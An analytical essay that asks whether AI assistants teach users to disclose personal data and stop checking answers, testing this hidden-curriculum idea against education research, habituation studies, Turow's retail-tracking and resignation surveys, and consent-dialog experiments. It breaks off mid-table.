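# Do AI assistants teach users to give up personal data and stop checking answers? The hidden-curriculum argument and its evidence

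## What a hidden curriculum is and how one could be shown to exist

A hidden curriculum is a set of lessons that people learn from the routines of an institution or product but that aren't part of its stated purpose. The term comes from research on schools, where pupils learn to queue, wait and please a teacher, although none of these is on the timetable. In 2017 the communication scholar Joseph Turow applied the idea to shops, arguing that loyalty programmes and tracking accustom shoppers to giving up personal data. Conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT may also have a hidden curriculum. People who use one every day may come to see telling it private things as normal, and they may stop checking its answers. Both claims are hard to test, mainly because several other processes lead to the same behaviour.

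### The idea in education

Philip Jackson, an American education researcher, coined the phrase "hidden curriculum" in *Life in Classrooms* (1968). He began one chapter, *The Daily Grind*, by counting the hours children spend in school. A school year of 180 six-hour days comes to a little over 1,000 hours, so a child who also attended kindergarten has spent some 7,000 hours in classrooms by the start of junior high school. The hours are repetitive, the rooms look alike, and attendance is compulsory. Under these conditions children have to learn to live with crowds, praise and power. A teacher who praises a correct answer, for instance, also rewards the pupil for waiting to speak and for not copying the answer from a neighbour. Pupils also learn less flattering skills, such as faking interest in a discussion, and Jackson counted these among the things it takes to do well at school. They barely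 notice the sights and smells of the classroom unless something is unusual, as when they come back to the building in the evening.

Using an AI assistant is repetitive and uniform, as school is, because users see the same text box and much the same tone of reply every day. But it is mostly voluntary, though some employers require it. This makes it harder than in a school to separate the effects of what users learn from the effects of who chooses to keep using the assistant.

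In 1970 Benson Snyder, a psychiatrist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The Hidden Curriculum*. The institute set more work than students could finish, so they learned to guess what the examinations would cover and neglect the rest. LibreTexts' *The Hidden Curriculum*, a page from an online textbook library, characterizes the demands Snyder described as unstated but inflexible, and as being about how and when students learn. Snyder thought that neither professors, administrators nor students wanted this outcome.

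In *What Should We Do with a Hidden Curriculum When We Find One?*, the philosopher Jane Roland Martin (1976) defined a hidden curriculum precisely enough to test for one. Her definition is based on "learning states", which can be beliefs, skills, attitudes or character traits. A setting's hidden curriculum consists of the learning states it produces that are unintended, or intended but not openly acknowledged to the learners, unless the learners are aware of them. Effects that are not learned, such as earache from a swimming course, do not count. A hidden curriculum can include beneficial learning. For example, if a teacher hangs up Picasso prints to brighten a room and one pupil comes to appreciate art, that appreciation is part of the hidden curriculum for that pupil.

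On this account, whether a lesson is hidden depends on the learners. It can be hidden from pupils even if sociologists know all about it, but it stops being hidden once the school acknowledges it openly enough for pupils to find out easily, even if they never do. For example, a software company that discloses in its privacy policy that it stores conversations has acknowledged the storage, but not that users might come to see it as normal over some months.

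Martin also held that almost any setting can have a hidden curriculum, including offices, petrol stations and neighbourhood streets, and that several settings can combine to produce the same lesson. This complicates the study of AI assistants, because a person who confides in a chatbot may have learned to do so from a decade of using search engines and social networks.

### Whose interest the lessons serve

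"Hidden" can mean undiscovered, like a cure for cancer, or deliberately concealed, like the penny in a children's game of Hide the Penny. Martin used these examples to point out that writers on schools switch between the two meanings. Some describe the lessons of schooling as by-products and then explain them as if someone had planned them.

Henry Giroux, in *Schooling and the Myth of Objectivity*, sorted the literature into traditional, liberal and radical approaches. He placed Jackson and the sociologist Robert Dreeben among the traditional writers, who treat the hidden curriculum as useful preparation for adult life. Liberal writers study how teachers and pupils negotiate what counts as knowledge. Giroux complained that the traditional writers take for granted the political and economic interests behind the values pupils absorb. He wanted researchers to examine the hidden curriculum as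 a form of social control that gives different classes different schooling.

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis made a claim of this kind in *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976). In the extract reproduced in New Learning Online's *Bowles and Gintis on Schooling in the United States*, they argued that dominant elites use education to reproduce the hierarchy of labour in people's minds, partly because relationships inside schools correspond to those at work. The claim can be tested, because if it is true, schools should reward the same traits that employers reward, and those traits should account for much of the link between years of schooling and later success.

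Olneck and Bills (1979) tested both predictions in *What Makes Sammy Run?*, using data on men from Kalamazoo, Michigan, who were 35 to 59 in the early 1970s. The men's tenth-grade teachers had rated them on nine traits, including cooperativeness, industriousness and "executive ability", and the researchers also had their test scores, English marks, occupations and earnings. Neither prediction held up. Of the nine traits, executive ability had the strongest correlation with later earnings (0.24) and the weakest with English marks (also 0.24, against 0.45 for industriousness). Holding the traits constant did not significantly weaken the link between schooling and success. However, the ratings were crude three-point scores from one nearly all-white sample, and Olneck and Bills did find hints that schools reward somewhat different traits in middle-class and working-class boys, as the theory implies.

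Bowles and Gintis (2002) later acknowledged that their book had not explored how individuals learn the lessons. Catherine Cornbleth, in the encyclopedia entry *Hidden Curriculum*, notes that researchers have paid far more attention to the messages of schooling than to whether pupils receive them, and that evidence of specific effects "remains sketchy". Many pupils appear to accept the school's values to get good grades but never adopt them.

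AI companies can gain from users who disclose a great deal and return often, but a hidden curriculum can exist without anyone gaining from it, and a possible gain doesn't prove that one exists. Snyder's students learned a lesson that served nobody, and the men from Kalamazoo do not seem to have learned the one that supposedly served employers. The tests below therefore leave a company's intentions aside.

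### Habituation and what resembles it

If using an assistant makes people less cautious, the most likely mechanism is habituation, which psychologists define as a decline in response caused by repeated stimulation and not by tired muscles or dulled senses. *Habituation to pain*, a review of studies on healthy volunteers, takes that definition from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues. Habituation is very widespread, and *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched but stops after enough touches.

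To rule out fatigue, experimenters change the stimulus. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* reports an experiment in which rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber, and did so less and less as the session went on. After half an hour, the same action switched on a light at the rear instead. The rats' activity rose above its baseline level, so fatigue could not explain the earlier decline. Gershman lists two related signs: the response to the old stimulus returns after a strong new one ("dishabituation"), and it returns at least in part after rest.

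The same check works for caution. Suppose a user hesitates before typing a medical diagnosis into a chatbot in January and no longer hesitates in June. If a reminder in a new form brings the hesitation back, habituation to the old reminder is a good explanation. If the user ignores the new reminder as readily as the old one, they may never have cared, may have given up, or may have decided that the assistant is safe.

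That last possibility is closer to habituation than it looks. In Gershman's model, an organism estimates from past signals how intense a stimulus is, and responds according to the probability that the true intensity exceeds a danger threshold:

response = Φ((x̂ − ψ) / σ)

Here x̂ is the organism's best estimate, σ its uncertainty, ψ the threshold, and Φ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the best estimate stays one unit below the threshold while repetition halves the uncertainty from 1 to 0.5, the response falls from about 16 per cent to about 2 per cent. It falls only because the organism has become surer of the same estimate. When the estimate lies above the threshold, the same formula gives a response that grows with repetition.

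On this view, habituation is a way of learning that something is harmless, so it is not irrational in itself. Whether it is rational in a particular case depends on what the repeated experience reveals about the danger. When a *Mimosa* keeps its leaflets open in the rain, its past exposure to raindrops is good evidence that they are harmless. Someone who tells an assistant about a debt and notices nothing bad that week has learned very little about where the information will be in five years. Someone who never checks answers also gets poor feedback, because many errors go unnoticed.

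Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and reliably exposes any error, while an uncaught error wastes thirty. Checking then saves time on average whenever more than one answer in fifteen is wrong. A user who stops checking because the error rate has dropped from one in ten to one in fifty is behaving sensibly, but one who stops while the rate stays at one in ten has drifted into overreliance, accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Checking falls in both cases, so researchers also need the error rate to tell them apart. It helps to know, too, whether the user still checks on harder or higher-stakes tasks.

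Habituation differs from both habit and resignation. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers with little thought, such as opening the assistant before considering a problem. Habits can also be good, such as a habit of checking answers. Resigned people want control over their data but believe they cannot have it, as surveys of shoppers have documented. They hand over the data but still mind doing so, whereas habituated people's worry has faded. An observer who sees only the behaviour will confuse resignation with habituation, but asking people a few questions about what they want and expect may distinguish them.

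### The two lessons attributed to AI assistants

The first alleged lesson is that self-disclosure to an assistant is normal. Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts, experiences, feelings or opinions. The second alleged lesson concerns deference, which means accepting an assistant's answer or advice in place of one's own judgement. Users supposedly learn that they can skip verification, which means comparing an answer with another source or with their own work before relying on it.

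People can learn to give up personal data without learning to stop checking answers, and the reverse. A lawyer might verify every citation an assistant produces and still paste in a client's confidential file. A tenant might remove every name from a lease before uploading it, then follow the assistant's reading of the lease without checking it. The two habits also require different evidence. Researchers can plant errors in an assistant's answers and count how many people accept them, because there is a correct answer to compare with. They have no such standard for disclosure, because whether someone shared too much depends on what they wanted, what they got in return and what happens to the data afterwards. A user who gives more detail may well get better help.

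### Five conditions

A claim that AI assistants have a hidden curriculum, in either version, should meet five conditions:

1. The behaviour changes with exposure and was not simply high from the start.
2. Use of the assistant causes the change, and selection or a better product does not explain it.
3. The lesson is unstated, or it contradicts what the company tells users.
4. Informed users would not endorse the result.
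5. The lesson carries over to other settings.

Change with exposure is the easiest of these to overlook. If people confide in a chatbot as freely in their first conversation as in their hundredth, they were already willing to do so before they used it. A single survey of current users cannot show whether use changed their behavior, and even a study that follows people from their first week may start too late if they learn quickly. The best baseline is one that researchers measure before first use.

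Showing that use is the cause is harder, because the people who remain after a year are not a random sample of those who began. New and long-term users can differ simply because some kinds of people are more likely to stay, which is called a selection effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 new users check half of all answers and the other 50 check a tenth, so that the average rate of checking is 30 per cent. If 30 of the careful users quit, perhaps because checking made the tool too slow to be worthwhile, the average falls to (20 × 50 + 50 × 10) / 70, or about 21 per cent. A chart of checking against length of use would show a drop of more than a quarter, although nobody's behaviour had changed. Selection can also hide learning. If 30 of the less careful users had left instead, the average would have risen to about 39 per cent, which could have hidden a real decline among those who stayed.

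Following the same individuals over time removes this error, but they could still check less for good reasons, such as a better product or a drift towards easier tasks. Randomly assigning people to use an assistant more or less deals with more of these problems, provided that the comparison group is doing something realistic. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that anyone measuring the harms of chatbots must compare chatbot use with whatever it replaces. For example, someone who now accepts an assistant's answer unchecked may previously have accepted the first search result unchecked too.

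One can mostly tell whether a lesson is unstated by comparing what companies tell users with what users come to do. If a company advertised that its assistant's answers need no checking, users who stopped checking would be following the open curriculum. A stated lesson can also become unstated over time. Cornbleth, drawing on the historian of education Elizabeth Vallance, points out that nineteenth-century American schoolbooks openly promoted punctuality and respect for authority, and that schools let these lessons become implicit once they could take them for granted.

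The requirement that informed users would reject the result is not part of Martin's definition, which also covers trivial and worthwhile lessons. It belongs here because critics who speak of a hidden curriculum in technology are making a complaint, and they would have little to complain about if fully informed users would gladly accept the lesson. The obvious test is to explain the lesson to users and see what they think and do. Martin recommended something similar for pupils, called consciousness raising, but warned that knowledge does not protect people who do not want to resist. The test is hard to interpret for resigned users, who may carry on as before without endorsing the lesson.

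Carry-over is the most demanding condition, and neither the evidence from education nor laboratory research gives reason to presume it. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviewed evidence that habituation can be tied to the context in which it takes place, so people who have become less cautious in a chat window might still be cautious on a bank's website. A proper test would measure behavior away from the assistant, such as how much people reveal on an unfamiliar form or whether they check a colleague's figures. A lesson that doesn't carry over could still harm someone who puts most of a working day's questions to one assistant.

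## Store tracking and loyalty programmes, Turow's original case

Joseph Turow combines a history of retailing with a claim about what shoppers learn. In a 2016 essay for the London School of Economics, he called retailing the leading edge of a hidden curriculum that was "teaching people what they have to give up in order to get along". He has strong evidence that stores track their customers closely, but weaker evidence that shoppers learn this lesson, and his own surveys suggest they may have learned something different from what he first described.

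### How shops came to track their customers

Before the 1840s, American peddlers and small merchants sized up each customer before deciding which goods to show and how much to charge. Department stores and chains replaced this with posted prices and open displays. Many of the people who ran these stores were Quakers, who thought it immoral to charge two people different amounts for the same thing. Turow regards the posted price as a democratic ideal and thinks tracking is undoing it.

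Online sellers put pressure on physical shops because they could record what each visitor looked at and tailor products and prices to match. Turow described the turning point to Waddell in a 2016 interview, *Incessant Consumer Surveillance Is Leaking Into Physical Stores*. In about 2011, a couple of weeks before Christmas, Amazon invited people to scan products in shops and buy them from Amazon for 5 per cent less. The offer took sales from the shops and showed Amazon what they were charging across the country. Target, a large American discount chain, responded by removing Amazon's products from its shelves. It also concluded that it had to track people in its stores at least as well as Amazon could track them online.

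Smartphones made that possible. Turow explains in *The Aisles Have Eyes* (2017) that retailers installed hundreds of thousands of beacons, cheap devices that detect a nearby phone if it has the right app and settings. The store can then send a coupon for whatever is on the nearest shelf. The app doesn't have to be the store's own. A company called InMarket put its software into many unrelated apps, so a magazine publisher's app could alert a shop when one of the magazine's readers walked in.

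Customers mostly experience all this as a benefit. Retailers say "loyalty programmes" among themselves but "rewards" to the public. In one of Turow's scenarios, a shopper scans items with a phone, receives discounts based on past purchases and skips the checkout queue. He concedes that some people would find this wonderful.

The last step in the argument is that shoppers get used to being tracked. They have many chances to, since Americans went to a supermarket about 1.5 times a week in 2015. Turow predicted that stores would have to get shoppers to accept tracking, and even welcome it, as part of their natural surroundings. He described the store to Waddell as a "training ground" for giving up data to every kind of institution, and he used himself as an example. When he applied for Global Entry, an American scheme for faster border checks, he submitted to face and hand scans, and he could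 imagine agreeing more readily the next time someone asked. However, he had avoided the scheme for years, and he did not say that shopping had changed his mind.

### A lesson that some marketers intended

Turow opens his book with a remark from a conference on shopping and connected devices, which the trade journal MediaPost held in Manhattan in August 2015. A vice president of one of the world's largest interactive advertising agencies was discussing the danger that shoppers would object to beacons. He suggested treating shoppers like "a frog in a pot of boiling water", by which he meant introducing each change slowly enough to seem normal. Nobody in the audience objected to the comparison, or to the prediction by Brandon Fischer, of the consultancy GroupM Next, that by 2028 half of all Americans would carry implants that communicate with retailers.

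Unlike the by-products of crowded classrooms, this is a lesson that someone plans. It can still be part of a hidden curriculum on Martin's definition, because an executive who describes the plan to other marketers has not acknowledged it to the shoppers who are supposed to learn the lesson.

The intention was only partial, though. The speaker worked for an agency, not a store, and the stores wanted shoppers to get used to tracking so that they could compete with Amazon. A remark at a conference is also evidence of what marketers hoped for, which can differ greatly from what happens. Fischer's forecast is now nearly due and is far from coming true.

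Savirimuthu (2017), in *Book review*, quotes a passage from *The Aisles Have Eyes* about "retraining customers to look for certain kinds of promotions" while they are in the aisle. This is training in a fairly literal sense, but a shopper could learn to look for promotions without changing their mind about privacy. Savirimuthu accepts the frog comparison but prefers one with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, because he thinks the appetite for discounts distracts shoppers from what is going on. If so, repetition has not made them less cautious.

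### Customer scores and the Target story

Stores use the data to estimate each customer's "lifetime value", typically over five years. Profitable customers receive deals to keep them coming back. Less profitable customers may still get occasional discounts to encourage them to spend more, but some retailers reduce their loyalty benefits. In one of Turow's examples, a department store detects a high-value customer's phone at the door, and a sales assistant greets her, holding a tablet that shows her photograph and browsing history. However, Turow found that companies sometimes charge loyal customers more because they expect them to stay anyway.

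Such scores could teach people to give up data by rewarding them for it. Turow had already met people who planned to change their behaviour to earn more points and better discounts. But shoppers can learn from a reward only if they can see what earned it, and they rarely know their score or how the store calculated it.

The best-known example of such inference is Target's attempt to identify pregnant customers. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) describes how Andrew Pole, a statistician at the company, studied changes in the purchases of women who had revealed their due dates by joining its baby registry. He identified about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that he could use to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and an estimated due date. He then scored all of Target's regular female shoppers nationwide and produced a list of tens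 of thousands who were probably pregnant.

Duhigg also told of a man who complained to a Target store near Minneapolis that it had sent his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. A few days later he apologised, having learned that she was due in August. Turow repeats the story as a case of a father learning of his daughter's pregnancy only because of a store's mailing. The evidence is weaker than this retelling implies, because Duhigg heard the story from an employee who took part in the conversation, and Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but refused to say which. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who founded the conference where Pole had presented his work. Siegel objected that nothing in the article connects this mailing to Pole's model. Piatetsky suggests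 that the girl may have been put in the wrong marketing segment by accident.

Duhigg's account of how Target disguised its advertising is more useful for judging what shoppers learned. The company sent test advertisements to a small random sample of women on Pole's list, and some reacted badly. Its marketers then began placing nappies next to a lawnmower, and baby clothes next to wineglasses, so that the selection looked random. "As long as we don't spook her, it works," an executive told Duhigg. The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, suggests a more ordinary reason for the mixture: many of the women who received the coupons were not pregnant. Suppose that 3 per cent of shoppers are pregnant, and that a score identifies 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Of every 10,000 shoppers, it would flag 240 who are pregnant and 485 who are not. A booklet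 of only baby products would then be irrelevant to about two-thirds of its recipients.

People get used to things they repeatedly notice. If the executive was right, Target was trying to keep women from noticing its surveillance, so it was not getting them used to being watched. The department store Nordstrom put up signs telling customers that it was watching them. According to Turow, there was a "mini-revolt" and the store had to pull back, so its shoppers had presumably not grown used to tracking either.

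Turow told Waddell that obfuscation is a major reason people accept tracking, which fits poorly with the boiling-frog comparison. A plain explanation of the tracking should make shoppers object if they didn't know about it, but not if they were used to it. The reactions at Target and Nordstrom fit ignorance better than habituation, but they are only two anecdotes from a time when in-store tracking was new.

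### What shoppers think of the exchange

Turow has run national surveys since 1999, and those from 2015 and 2022 included direct questions about data and discounts. For the 2015 survey, interviewers telephoned 1,506 American adults who used the internet. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper used the answers to argue against marketers' claim that people knowingly exchange data for benefits.

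Respondents judged three exchanges of personal data for a benefit. Only 8 per cent agreed that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. Some 27 per cent agreed that a store may monitor what they do online while they are there in return for free Wi-Fi, and 42 per cent agreed that a store may use what it knows about them to build a picture of them that improves its services. About 4 per cent agreed with all three. Even on a looser measure, which averaged each person's answers, only 21 per cent accepted the idea of a trade.

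Two other statements measured resignation, and the interviewers mixed them in with unrelated ones so that nobody would guess their purpose. The first was "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online", and the second was "I've come to accept that I have little control over what marketers can ...". People who agreed with both counted as resigned, and 58 per cent did.

The interviewers also asked respondents whether they would accept discounts from the supermarket where they shopped most often in exchange for letting it collect information about all their grocery purchases. Forty-three per cent said they would and 52 per cent said they would not. Since so few people thought such exchanges fair, Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up data are more likely to be resigned than to be weighing what they gain against what they lose.

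The researchers' figures do not show that resignation makes people accept the supermarket's offer. Of those who would take the discount, 57 per cent were resigned, compared with 58 per cent of the whole sample. This means that about 42 per cent of resigned people would accept, compared with about 44 per cent of everyone else. Acceptance was much more closely linked to belief in the trade. About two-thirds of those who believed in the trade on the looser measure would take the discount, compared with little more than a third of the others. The researchers also found that willingness to accept various versions of the offer had a correlation of 0.56 with belief in the trade and of −0.01 with resignation.

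### The case for a fair trade

The opposing view is that shoppers know roughly what they are giving up and think it worthwhile. Its best-known academic source is the privacy researcher Alan Westin, who divided Americans into types by their attitudes to privacy. One type was the "privacy pragmatist". *We aren’t “rational actors” when it comes to privacy*, a Policy & Internet interview with Turow's co-author Nora Draper, describes pragmatists as wary about personal data but willing to disclose it when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A 2014 Yahoo report on online advertising similarly concluded that Americans become willing to share data as they recognise what they gain. Scott Howe, who ran the data broker Acxiom, made a more careful case, accepting that information bearing on health, jobs or insurance needs special treatment but arguing that the fact that somebody is a sports fan does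 not.

Time's *How Target Knew a High School Girl Was Pregnant* argued that people care about privacy in principle but don't mind tracking enough to change their behaviour.

Some of the 2015 results fit the fair-trade view better than Turow and colleagues allowed. One of the three exchanges they asked about involved collecting data without the person's knowledge, which is not really a trade. Only 8 per cent agreed with it, so no more than 8 per cent could have agreed with all three, however much people liked ordinary loyalty cards.

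The interviewers also asked those who took the supermarket's discount whether they would still accept it if the store used their purchases to infer particular things about them. Acceptance dropped from 43 per cent of the sample to 33 per cent when the store would infer whether they bought low-fat foods, to 21 per cent for their family's health and to 19 per cent for their ethnic background. This is what one would expect of people who weigh what they give up against what they get, because the store would be learning more sensitive things about them for the same discount. Turow and colleagues, however, took it as evidence against cost-benefit reasoning. The respondents were also consistent, since those who refused to let the store infer when they took holidays generally refused the more sensitive inferences too.

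The researchers gave everyone a true-or-false quiz on what marketers do and what the law permits. People who scored higher were more likely to accept discounts for data, and this link was stronger among those who were not resigned. This is a further problem for the critics, because if shoppers accepted mainly out of ignorance, we would expect the better informed to be more reluctant.

Still, even the well informed didn't know all the terms of the trade. Half of the sample got six or fewer of the 13 quiz questions right. About 38 per cent wrongly believed that a supermarket legally needs permission before it sells information about their food purchases, and 56 per cent believed the same of a pharmacy selling data on over-the-counter medicines. People with these beliefs aren't making the informed trade that Westin's pragmatist is supposed to make. Howe's distinction between sensitive and harmless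 data is also a problem, because companies can infer the former from the latter, even from a purchase as innocuous as unscented lotion.

Shoppers also can't easily tell whether a loyalty discount is real. A store that charges $5 for a box of cereal, or $4 with a loyalty card, may be paying customers a dollar for their data. Or it may have raised the price from $4 when it introduced the card, in which case it is charging a dollar to customers who keep their data private. Defenders of trading data for discounts assume the first explanation, while critics suspect the second. Neither survey could settle this, because the answer depends on what the store would have charged without the card.

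### From 58 to 74 per cent

*Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) describes the later survey, which covered 2,014 adults in August and September 2022. An unrestricted grant from Facebook paid for it. The share of people who were resigned had reached 74 per cent. Only 14 per cent agreed that companies can be trusted to use their data with their best interests in mind, and 18 per cent said they didn't care what companies learned about them online.

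| Percentage who | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| want control over what marketers can learn | 84 | 91 |
| say they have little control | 65 | 79 |
| agree with both (resigned) | 58 | 74 |
| think a discount makes secret collection fair | 8 | 11 |
| think a store may monitor people on its Wi-Fi | 27 | 31 |
| think a store may build a picture of them to improve service | 42 | 39 |
| would take the supermarket's discount | 43 | 47 |

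Part of the 16-point rise over seven years may be due to wording. In 2015 people agreed or disagreed that they had "come to accept" having little control. The article on the 2022 survey uses "come to believe". *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, an earlier report on the same survey by Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, uses "accept" in the text and "believe" in the table of results. If respondents in 2022 did hear "believe", the statement was easier to agree with than in 2015, since people can believe they have little control without accepting it.

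This affects the result a great deal because almost everyone wants control, so the measure of resignation depends mostly on whether people agree with the other statement. If answers to the two statements had been unrelated, 55 per cent of people would have agreed with both in 2015 and 72 per cent in 2022. The actual figures were only 2 or 3 points higher.

The method changed too, from telephone in 2015 to mostly web in 2022, when 1,919 of the 2,014 respondents filled in an online form. This may have affected their answers. Both surveys asked, in the same words, whether an online store may legally charge people different prices depending on where they are located. The proportion who said they didn't know rose from 10 per cent to 38 per cent. People probably find it easier to admit ignorance on a web form, since it seems unlikely that so many Americans forgot the answer. The form may also make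 it easier to admit to feeling powerless.

Even if the two surveys had asked identical questions, they would be limited as evidence of learning. They are a repeated cross-section, which puts similar questions to different people each time. This can show that a population has changed, but not that any individual has, because some people reached adulthood between the surveys and others died. It also cannot show why the population changed. Those seven years included the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and such news could make people feel powerless whether or not they used loyalty cards. To connect resignation with shopping, the researchers would at least have had to compare frequent users of loyalty programmes with people who rarely use them, and their published analyses do not make that comparison.

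Repeated cross-sectional surveys can still count against a claim about learning. If stores were teaching Americans that tracking is natural, we would expect more of them to call it fair over time. Agreement rose by 3 or 4 points on two of the exchanges and fell by 3 on the other. Each survey had a margin of error of about 3 points, and the method changed between surveys, so these shifts are no real sign of growing approval.

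### Acceptance, habituation or surrender

People who had got used to tracking would know that they had little control and no longer mind. The surveys found few people like this. Only 7 per cent of the sample in 2015 and 5 per cent in 2022 reported having little control but were not classed as resigned. Most people had noticed the tracking and remained worried about it, but put up with it. In 2022, 80 per cent agreed that what companies know about them can hurt them.

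This doesn't quite rule out habituation. A worry that has faded at the checkout may return when an interviewer brings up the subject, just as a habituated animal responds again after a strong new stimulus. Similarly, Turow told Waddell that young adults who do reckless things online are much more careful "in the calm of an interview". To find out whether the worry fades during shopping, researchers would need to measure it in the store, for example by varying how customers are asked for their details at the till and seeing who hesitates.

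Turow and colleagues think their respondents surrendered data without consenting. In their view, people can consent only if they understand what companies do with data and believe they have a say in it. They judged that 77 per cent of respondents lacked the necessary knowledge because they answered nine or fewer of 17 quiz questions correctly. Only 5 per cent of the sample both passed the quiz and were not resigned.

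That may be a fair description of online tracking, which is hard to see and harder to avoid. It fits the supermarket's offer less well, because people could refuse it and about half of them did. By 2022, however, resignation was associated with accepting the discount. Of those who said yes, 81 per cent were resigned, which works out to about half of resigned people accepting, compared with about a third of the others. Perhaps more people had concluded that refusing was pointless, or perhaps people who regularly took such deals had come to describe themselves as powerless.

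The word "surrender" also overstates how many people have given up. In the same survey, only 46 per cent agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their personal data. So at least 28 per cent of the sample met the researchers' definition of resigned but did not agree that trying made no difference.

Turow and colleagues predicted that people a generation from now will take tracking for granted, not that they already do. Age differences in resignation do not show whether this shift is under way. In 2022, 69 per cent of adults aged 18 to 35 were resigned, compared with 80 per cent of those over 75. Younger adults may be less resigned because they have stopped wanting control, which would support the forecast, or because they think they have more of it. The published breakdown does not separate these two explanations.

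### Whether companies cultivate resignation

In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow argued that people are rational to resign themselves to surveillance they cannot realistically escape, and that companies' routine practices encourage this resignation. One of their examples is the name "privacy policy", which can make a company appear to offer protection while it reserves the right to do almost anything with people's data. In 2015, 65 per cent of respondents did not know that a website with such a policy may still share their information without permission, and in 2022 the figure was 56 per cent.

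Draper had developed part of the argument in a 2017 article, which she discussed with Policy & Internet. She drew on the anthropologists Peter Benson and Stuart Kirsch, who described how corporations discourage collective action by encouraging a sense that nothing can change. She suggested that privacy settings can indirectly do the same. Someone who posts a photograph on a social network can choose which friends see it, but has little say over what the company does with the data attached to it. If something goes wrong, they tend to blame themselves for choosing the wrong settings. Draper left open whether companies do this deliberately.

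On this account, the hidden curriculum instead teaches shoppers that it is useless to object. They can learn this without coming to think that tracking is natural or fair. This account fits the surveys better, and also the phrase about what people "have to give up". What shoppers learn is still a hidden curriculum by Martin's definition, and they resemble pupils who go along with a school's values only to get their grades.

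The argument is weakest where it links resignation to the companies' behaviour. In 2015, people who scored higher on the quiz were more resigned. If confusing policies and settings produced resignation, one might expect the most confused people to be the most resigned. In 2022, 84 per cent of those with more than a bachelor's degree were resigned, compared with 70 per cent of those with a high-school education or less. Draper and Turow can reply that the well informed are the ones who know how much work it would take to regain control. That is plausible, but it makes resignation look more like an accurate judgement of the situation than something companies have instilled.

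If shoppers had an easy and effective way to refuse tracking, many resigned shoppers would use it, while habituated shoppers would have little reason to.

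## Consent pop-ups and a field experiment with 80,000 users

People can refuse a consent dialog just by clicking a different button, yet many click "accept" almost at once. They may be resigned, happy with the terms, or clicking before they take in what the dialog is about. If the last explanation is right, years of pop-ups have taught people to agree without reading, which is the opposite of what a consent notice is for.

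### Polite requests and reflexive clicks

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, ran a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online anonymisation tool. They varied three features of a typical consent dialog in a 2 × 2 × 3 design, which produced twelve versions. Some versions made the request politely, and some had button texts that presented the decision as voluntary. If each version went to an equal share of users, about 6,700 people saw each one, so chance would seldom make the consent rates of two versions differ by more than 2 percentage points.

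Both changes made people less likely to consent, although findings in social psychology had suggested that politeness would have the opposite effect. People were more likely to accept when the dialog looked more like an end-user licence agreement, the legal text they must accept before installing most software.

Böhme and Köpsell explain these results by distinguishing people who respond systematically, reading the text and weighing the request, from people who respond heuristically, going by a quick cue such as the look of the dialog. They treated a slow response or a visit to the online help as a sign of systematic processing, and a fast click as a sign of a reflex. Response time and help use are both rough indicators. Someone who already trusts the tool's makers can agree quickly and deliberately, and a slow response may only mean that the person was distracted.

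On this account, politeness can persuade readers and still reduce consent. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 80 per cent of users accept a standard dialog by reflex and half of the other 20 per cent agree after reading it, for a total of 90 per cent. A polite version looks less familiar, so only 70 per cent accept by reflex, but 60 per cent of those who read it agree. Total consent then falls to 88 per cent. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that their data showed this pattern, with a subtle positive effect from politeness and a stronger negative one from heuristic processing.

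### Habit or apparent compulsion

To explain why people respond by reflex to something that looks like a licence agreement, Böhme and Köpsell wrote that participants "seem to be habituated to coercive interception dialogs", presumably because licence agreements are everywhere. Nobody can install a program without accepting its licence, so reading the text rarely changes what people do. After enough installations, the familiar layout may be enough to make them click. Strictly speaking, "habituation" refers only to the loss of attention behind the click, which is itself a habit.

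The inference is indirect, because Böhme and Köpsell did not measure how many licence agreements each user had seen. They showed that people respond differently to different dialogs, but not that experience had changed anyone's response. A dialog that resembles a licence may also look compulsory. A newcomer to computers could reasonably conclude from a block of legal text above an "accept" button that the program won't work unless they accept. Berens, Dietmann and colleagues (2022), in *Cookie Disclaimers*, found that people's reasons for accepting all cookies included both habituation and the fear of losing access to the site.

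Response times don't show whether people accepted through habituation or because they thought they had no choice, since a glance at the pop-up can be enough to give that impression. A better test would be to add a prominent line to the licence-like version saying that the program works equally well for those who decline. If consent then fell to the level of the other versions, the better explanation would be that people had thought they had to accept. If people kept accepting as quickly as before, they probably hadn't read the line, which would favour habituation.

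*Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2020) cites this result for the claim that users have been habituated to clicking consent dialogs away, but omits the original hedges, "seem" and "presumably".

### Counting the repetitions

To show that repetition itself dulls attention, researchers have to control how often people see a dialog. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues did this in *Your Attention Please* (2013) with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers dismissed a series of pop-ups with the same layout. One field was irrelevant at first but later contained information they needed to answer correctly. In some versions, workers had to do something, such as move the mouse across the field, before they could click "yes". Workers who saw these versions were two to three times more likely to notice the new message than those who saw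 an ordinary dialog.

In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), the same team also varied how many pop-ups people saw before the message changed. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with the original software. The table gives the percentage of people who clicked "no" the first time the message told them to.

| Pop-ups seen before the change | Ordinary dialog, 2014 | Ordinary dialog, 2019 | Mouse movement required, 2014 | Mouse movement required, 2019 |
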